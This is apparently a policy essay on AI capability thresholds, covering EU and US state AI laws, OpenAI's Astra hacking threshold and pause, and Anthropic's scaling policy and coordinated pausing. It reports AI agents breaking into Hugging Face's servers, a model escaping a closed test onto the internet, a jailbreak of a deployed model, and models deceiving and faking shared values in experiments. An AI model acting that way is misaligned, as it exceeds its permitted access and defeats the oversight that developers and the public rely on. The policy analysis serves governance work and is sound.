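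OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The monitoring can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT can review a stopped task and continue, but a business that connects its own software to the model loses the task.

The Critical rating caused only part of this loss. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, completed 5% of requests for demonstration attacks, so ordinary users had very little to lose. Approved defenders lost the most because they had to wait for a better model while attackers looked for flaws with whatever tools they had. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

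### The threshold or the July incident?

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, and its tests in August showed that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent.

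The dates suggest that the incident explains more than that statement implies. B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reports that training had already resumed by the 18 August announcement. The two-week pause must therefore have started by about 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI also described the pause as coming after the Hugging Face incident. The threshold therefore probably did not cause the pause, which was the most dramatic part of OpenAI's response and the part that made headlines.

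| What OpenAI did | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident, until each kind of work had new controls | The incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | The incident |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
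| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | The threshold |
| Monitored all of Astra's use of software tools | From 7 August | The threshold |
| Limited Astra's strongest hacking functions to selected users | From 3 September | The threshold, though earlier models had similar limits |

The threshold itself still had substantial effects. Because Astra was unreleased, people outside OpenAI didn't know its abilities and couldn't have demanded special treatment for it. OpenAI announced its concern within a day of forming it and told the White House voluntarily, according to an official quoted by Axios. Without a named level above High, OpenAI could have described the same results as a strong improvement and released Astra with somewhat better filters.

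Anthropic is a rough comparison because it had also disclosed break-ins by its models that summer, but its policy no longer had a threshold for hacking. When OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is consistent with the idea that a written threshold makes a company more likely to act, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI's incident was also more alarming. It was the only one of the recent cases in which a model had escaped from a closed test onto the internet, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

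Political pressure was growing too. More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. The week before the 18 August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to pause. Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Sanders' letter came too late to explain the first Astra announcement, but this pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to publicise a pause it had already finished.

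The incident may also have affected how OpenAI interpreted its test results. After the break-in, OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had rated its new model only High and been wrong. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have responded to the same few days of tests by waiting for more evidence before saying anything.

Competition may have made it easier for OpenAI to announce a Critical rating, which implies that a model is exceptionally capable, but it could also have pushed the company to release Astra sooner, since every week of delay gives rivals time to catch up. On 7 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long" (*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). There is no direct evidence that competition shortened the delay, but OpenAI wrote the new safety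 standard, decided when Astra met it, and stood to lose customers until it did.

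## How do laws and bills use capability?

No government set the standard that Astra had to meet. OpenAI was already subject to laws in the EU and California, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The three state laws use compute and revenue to determine which developers they cover, then require the largest of those developers to write their own capability thresholds. In the EU, the legal test is capability itself, but applying it relies heavily on a compute threshold.

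### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It doesn't list specific abilities or set a pass mark.

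The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a developer believes that its 3 × 10^25 FLOP model is harmless. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 52*, it must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission isn't convinced. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines let a developer base this argument on the model's capabilities. Low scores would help the developer's case, so the Commission should be wary of tests that the developer ran itself.

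The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but it must justify the decision. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission's research centre has published outside studies to support such decisions, including Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). Of the four laws, only the EU's can cover a model trained with little compute because of the model's capabilities.

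*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can ask for new safeguards if an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to giving a government a capability trigger, but the article doesn't specify what test result would justify such a request.

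Developers write the more detailed thresholds themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For each systemic risk, such as help with weapons or hacking, signatories promise to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. They must include at least one tier above the level the model has reached and allow a safety margin. Because each company defines its own tiers, two companies could put the same model in different ones.

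### California's template

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

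Most of the duties that depend on capability apply only to large developers. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards based on the results. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

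The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These behaviors resemble capability milestones, but the law doesn't set a test for any of them, so each developer decides what evidence would show that its model had the capability.

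A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that expected its next model to cross a threshold could probably raise the threshold first. Developers also often revise their frameworks for legitimate reasons, as Anthropic's repeated changes in 2026 show, so a regulator could find it hard to tell which revisions are meant to avoid a threshold.

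Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. When a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, the escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not automatically qualify.

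### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered smaller models trained from a larger one to have similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on JD Supra. Of all the versions of the three state laws, this one came closest to using capability to decide which models to cover.

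The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses California's compute and revenue tests and has no special rule for these distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can also write further rules.

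Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Another law firm, Akerman, had pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. It bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying an auditor's pay to the result. But a developer that followed its own rules could pass the audit even if its threshold was far too high.

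| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption, and any others the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | Mostly developers, though the Commission can act on an official evaluation | Developers | Developers | Developers |
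| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The penalties differ even more than the scope. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million.

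### Why legislators leave the thresholds to developers

The three state laws use compute or revenue to decide whom to regulate and leave the capability thresholds to developers, a pattern commonly observed in legislation. The EU's law follows this pattern less closely, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities and ask for safeguards after an official evaluation.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and the law mostly makes those voluntary frameworks compulsory.

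From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change who the law covers. It must consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test does badly on all three. The legislators also acknowledged that smaller developers' models might become dangerous and require another law. They may need that law soon, because the compute needed for a given capability is falling fast.

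### One model under two laws

Suppose a company trains a model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in both the EU and California. The company had $300 million in revenue last year. Its own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without human help.

The model is above the EU's compute threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risk from its hacking skills. If the company does too little, the Commission can ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of the company's turnover is less than that.

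In California, the same model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 imposes no safety duties on the company, despite the alarming test results.

The outcome in California changes if the company is larger or uses more compute:

| Training compute and revenue | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $300 million | Testing and mitigation of systemic risks | No safety duties |
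| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million | The same | A basic report on each new model and incident reports |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $600 million | The same | A safety framework, which the company must follow, and published summaries of its risk assessments |

In the second case, the basic report covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to mention hacking. Under California's law, the model's capability matters only in the third case, and even then the company's own framework determines what happens.

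### A federal test with a classified threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to work with the federal government before releasing a model (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to identify and assess "covered frontier AI models" (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Benchmark results therefore help determine which models are covered, which gives capability a larger role than it has in the state laws.

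Keeping the benchmarks classified makes it harder for developers to train for them. It also makes it hard for a developer to know in advance whether its model will be covered, and for outsiders to check whether officials treat all companies alike.

The government also intervened more forcefully that month. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes a "federal suspension" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 soon after its launch. FGS Global reports that the government cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

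The government and Anthropic then began working on a shared technical framework for evaluating jailbreaks, though the models were still offline in late June. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The two sides had clearly not agreed beforehand how serious a weakness had to be to justify taking a model offline.

Congress may override the state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, which FGS Global considers its most consequential provision.

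### Anthropic's legislative proposal

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would go much further than the state laws. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, Anthropic's compute threshold would cover that capability for about a year longer than the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

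Anthropic says this scope covers models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but neither test measures capability. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a covered developer would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to start using an independent evaluator with access to its unredacted report and its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and would generally be free to criticise the developer, as long as it protected confidential information. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its misalignment risks, a power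 the proposal would take away.

Anthropic offers several options for blocking dangerous models. In one, a government agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little access. It could also act if the developer or evaluator found that the deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

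In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes a stricter system, which he compares to the Federal Aviation Administration. He writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. But an airliner needs approval before it carries passengers, while his proposal relies on assessments of models "as deployed", so the agency might be able to block a developer's next model but not stop the release of the one that first proved dangerous. A law based on the proposal should specify that the outside evaluation comes before release.

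### Would it favour large companies?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. His charge predates this proposal but applies to it too. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so the new duties would cost it less than they would a rival starting from nothing.

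One reply is that the revenue and spending tests exempt small developers. The proposal also suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, and a fast route to court for developers that think the agency has treated them unfairly. These answers are good for startups but weaker for a challenger that spends just over $1 billion a year on research and has little revenue.

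The exemption also has a serious drawback. A company with $400 million of AI revenue and $900 million of research spending would be exempt even if its model matched Astra at hacking. Raising the thresholds would make the law fairer to smaller competitors but leave a larger number of dangerous models outside it.

Another objection is that the necessary tests aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint from OpenAI because the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The same is partly true of Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic accepts that no mature system of independent evaluation exists and suggests that governments could begin with lighter enforcement.

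In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought detailed rules were premature because legislators might create pointless work while missing the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. This example is a good argument for testing models for hacking, where an expert can check whether an attack works, but a weaker one for blocking a model over loss of control, which researchers still have no settled way to measure.

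Officials could also abuse the power to block a model by using it against a company they disliked. The June dispute shows how easily a developer and a government can disagree about the evidence. Anthropic suggests limiting the agency to the listed violations or requiring it to go to court before imposing a remedy. A law could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would make the power harder to misuse, but the agency could not act on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. A better compromise would let the agency act on its own assessment in an emergency, but only for a short period unless a court agreed to extend it.

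### A published map from conditions to responses

Before the June suspension, the government could have published a list of the conditions under which it would intervene and what it would do in each case. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and co-authors proposed something like this in 2024. Transformer quotes their call for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions in society to candidate policy responses. The conditions could be specific model capabilities or harms that have already occurred.

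A law might require developers to verify the identity of anyone who wants unrestricted access to a model if a controlled trial shows that the model doubles novices' success at hazardous laboratory work. Another might require software companies to repair serious flaws within a week if criminals use AI to cause $1 billion of damage in a year. Both examples are invented. The first is an if-then commitment made by a government instead of a company. The second depends on harm, so it could apply even if nobody had predicted which capability would cause the damage.

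According to Transformer's essay, anyone who calls for evidence-based policy but refuses to name conditions like these may really want to prevent regulation. That is a fair challenge, but a critic could reasonably reply that some conditions are hard to specify in advance.

Policymakers disagree about who should write the entries. Some want companies to write them voluntarily, others want governments to require companies to write and follow them, and others want governments to write them. The essay argues for requiring companies to write and follow them, with official guidance, on the grounds that detailed government triggers are premature. The state laws have since taken much the same approach. A published blueprint could provide the guidance, and governments could turn individual entries into law once reliable tests existed.

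Conditions based on harm are limited because a government can't wait for the first engineered pandemic before restricting models that could help cause one. The blueprint also only lists candidate responses, which a government could ignore unless a law assigns someone to monitor each condition and requires that person to act.

### Triggers based on economic effects

Waiting for measured effects makes more sense when the harm is gradual and the government can compensate people for it. Amodei proposes that governments first track job losses from AI more closely and encourage employers to keep their workers. If AI causes large and permanent job losses, he thinks governments will probably need to provide long-term income support, perhaps including a universal basic income. He doesn't say how large the losses would have to be.

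Economists have proposed more precise triggers for recession aid. In 2019, Claudia Sahm suggested that the US government automatically send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The US already extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes set levels.

Sahm's rule could miss slow job losses from AI because it responds only to sudden increases in unemployment. If unemployment rose by 0.04 percentage points every month, it would never be more than 0.48 points above its low of the previous year, and it could rise by 2.4 points over five years without triggering a payment. A trigger for AI would therefore also need a fixed reference point, such as the employment rate in 2025. Employment is a better measure than unemployment here because people who give up looking for work no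 longer count as unemployed.

Support could also grow as employment falls, instead of starting all at once. Suppose every adult received $100 a month for each percentage point by which employment had fallen below its 2025 level. After a three-point fall, each adult would receive $300 a month, and an error of 0.2 points in the statistics would change the payment by only $20. With a single threshold, the same error could determine whether anyone was paid. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, applies a similar idea to companies. AI developers would promise in advance to give away a share of any profits above a very high level, and the share would increase as profits grew.

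Amodei also suggests wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. Each person's loss triggers the payment, so the government doesn't have to decide when AI has harmed the whole economy. It also doesn't have to prove that AI caused a particular job loss, which would often be impossible. The scheme would also pay people who lost their jobs for other reasons. This would make it more expensive, but those people need the money too.

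## Should reaching a threshold force a pause?

Mistiming a pause can do more harm than paying wage insurance too early, which wastes some money. A developer that pauses too early may lose its customers and its lead, and one that pauses too late may already have built something it can't control. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, having never paused under it. Most proposals since then have been for joint pauses by several companies or countries.

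### The case for promising in advance

A company that waits for the test results before deciding whether to pause has to weigh a certain loss of revenue against harm that may never happen and would fall mostly on other people. The decision is easier a year earlier, when there is no finished model to hold back. Supporters of early safety frameworks often compared them to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

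In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's public promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. A pause would have shown rivals and governments that Anthropic took the risk seriously, because pausing is expensive. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release would get the same reaction.

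The third argument is urgency. In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to help developers plan which protections they needed and by when. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without something very similar to its old policy. The work involved many teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into products and keep them inexpensive to run, other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, and cloud partners had to run the same filters. A public goal gave all these groups a reason to cooperate.

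Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that about ten hours' work is still enough to jailbreak almost any model, which would barely slow a serious attacker. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

Even if the filters were worth it, they are better evidence for setting public goals than for requiring pauses. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the leadership had publicly declared the goal. Missing it would have been embarrassing whether or not the company had to stop training.

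### What Anthropic changed

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for a model that could double the pace of AI research. Anthropic promised to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings. It recommended that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers couldn't use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to meeting that standard alone.

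The policy still contained some promises to delay, but they depended on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI research, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
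| All competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises will rarely apply. The first two require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are building, and outsiders knew little about Astra's hacking ability until OpenAI chose to announce it. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

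Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are also dangerous. The report must describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals aren't hard commitments, but the company promised to grade its progress publicly.

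### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's main objection to a unilateral pause is that rivals would continue. Suppose the leading company is L months ahead and pauses for P months, and nobody else changes course. The most the pause can delay the next dangerous capability is

min(P, L)

If a company with a two-month lead pauses for a year, it delays the capability by two months and then spends ten months behind. Anthropic likewise argues in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky adds that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone stop racing.

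The formula leaves out two possible benefits of pausing. Rivals copy the leader's models and methods, so they might slow down too, and the pause might persuade a government to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its competitors raise money and recruit.

The old policy was generally understood to require protection against state-backed theft once models reached its next thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without a pause that could last for years, or restrictions with much the same effect. RAND, a US research organisation, had judged that no one could yet achieve its highest level of security for model weights.

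According to Karnofsky, the distant goal also failed to create urgency. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away. He says a runner likewise gets a better time by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat a world record.

But a pause was meant for cases where a company can't reach the required safeguard. If a company can't protect a model that would be dangerous if stolen, then under the original logic it shouldn't build the model yet. Karnofsky's second reason therefore depends heavily on his first, that someone else would build it anyway.

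His third reason is what he calls the "grey zone". A developer can show that risk is low only if even its pessimistic estimates are below the acceptable limit, and that risk is high only if even its optimistic estimates are above it. When the limit falls between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates, the developer can show neither. Anthropic was in this position after its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.

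In its 2023 proposal, METR assumed that a company in trouble could announce an immediate catastrophic danger and rally governments. Karnofsky now thinks this was mistaken. He expects that companies will become unable to show that risk is low long before they can convince anyone that it is high, and that a pause in the meantime would seem like a false alarm. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and has described them in a private document, but he has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule.

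The grey zone is real for biological weapons, where even a long laboratory trial left the answer unclear. It was much shorter for hacking, where OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming it, because experts could safely test whether Astra's attacks worked. An automatic pause is therefore easier to defend for hacking than for biology. The grey zone is also a problem for Karnofsky's alternative, since a company that waits for convincing evidence of danger before pausing may get that evidence too late.

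### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's policy had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

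Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned for strong safeguards and could weaken them if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise, and Anthropic employees encouraged that reading. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't later back out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated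 clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He answers the complaint that a company can revise such a policy whenever it likes by saying that this revision took about a year of work. That is some evidence that the policy is hard to change, but it is weak protection for outsiders, who had no vote on the result.

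Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the rule. He doesn't think the company should pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes it harder for companies to reach future agreements with each other or with governments. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a collective pause, because each participant has to believe that the others will stop.

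Williams and Freund had mixed views on Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Their initial reaction was "rather negative", particularly because the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the third. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also valued the new risk reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

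They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum safety staffing or spending, or required board approval for any release above a certain capability level. Both suggestions are good because neither depends on what rivals do.

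Karnofsky writes that he doesn't believe any leading company will significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra six months later is a modest counterexample, though it was short and followed an embarrassing security incident.

### Lines that models have already crossed

Some people argue that developers should already have paused. Under a "retroactive if-then commitment", companies would ask what limits they would have set several years ago and act as if they had promised to keep them. In 2020, for example, a developer might have agreed to stop if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' values. Models have since done both in experiments, and development has continued. Supporters want companies to pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

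Forcing a pause at a threshold is a useful check on the tendency to stop worrying about a behaviour once it becomes familiar. In a related case, Anthropic's 2023 policy treated an early ability to survive and spread without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. The checkpoint would no longer require those safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough to need them.

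Anthropic may have changed its threshold because it learned something or because the threshold was inconvenient. Enforcing a retroactive commitment doesn't help us tell which, because it means assuming that the earlier judgment was better. People in 2020 also had little idea what these behaviours would look like in practice. Deception in an experiment designed to provoke it is less alarming than deception in ordinary use, and people writing a promise in 2020 might not have distinguished between them. The proposed condition for restarting is also weak, because safety researchers may never agree.

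A better rule would require a company that wants to drop a threshold to explain what it has learned, well before any of its models reach that threshold.

### One developer's result, everyone's pause

If the main problem with pausing alone is that rivals continue, the trigger could apply to them too. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme of this kind for GovAI in 2023. It has five steps:

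1. Developers, or outside testers, evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model and investigates, and developers put adequate safeguards in place.
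5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

The scheme could rest on anything from public pressure to law:

| Version | Who enforces it | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Developers can ignore it |
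| A contract between developers | The developers, through financial penalties | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a company could pay the penalty and carry on |
| A shared auditor | The auditor, under its agreement with each developer | The auditor | Developers must trust one body with enormous power over them |
| A legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

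Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what was desirable and what was realistic, with a legal requirement to follow eventually. An auditor might also reduce the competition-law problem. If rival companies agree to hold back products, a court may treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. If the auditor passes on the warning, the companies don't need to discuss their plans with each other. In 2023, METR seemed to be the only organisation able to do this, and it still does most of this kind of work.

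Companies could abuse a shared trigger. The leading company could falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals, and a company that was behind could do the same to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, then apply what they had learned to a large model as soon as the pause ended. Capability could then jump, and the pause would have delayed progress less than expected.

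A pause that covers one class of models may shift work to another, so it matters which models count as "similar". When OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026, computing for Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But computing for OpenAI's other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the fall.

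The events of August 2026 were also a rough test of the voluntary version. OpenAI publicly announced its concern about Astra, much as the scheme requires, but Anthropic saw no need to pause. Public pressure alone did not produce a shared pause, though one case doesn't prove that companies will never follow each other.

### Anthropic's call for a shared brake

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* proposed preparing for a pause before anyone needed one. The proposal addressed the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, although people were still better at choosing what to work on.

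Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Verification would matter because any company that secretly continued could take the lead. It would also be harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips have many legitimate uses.

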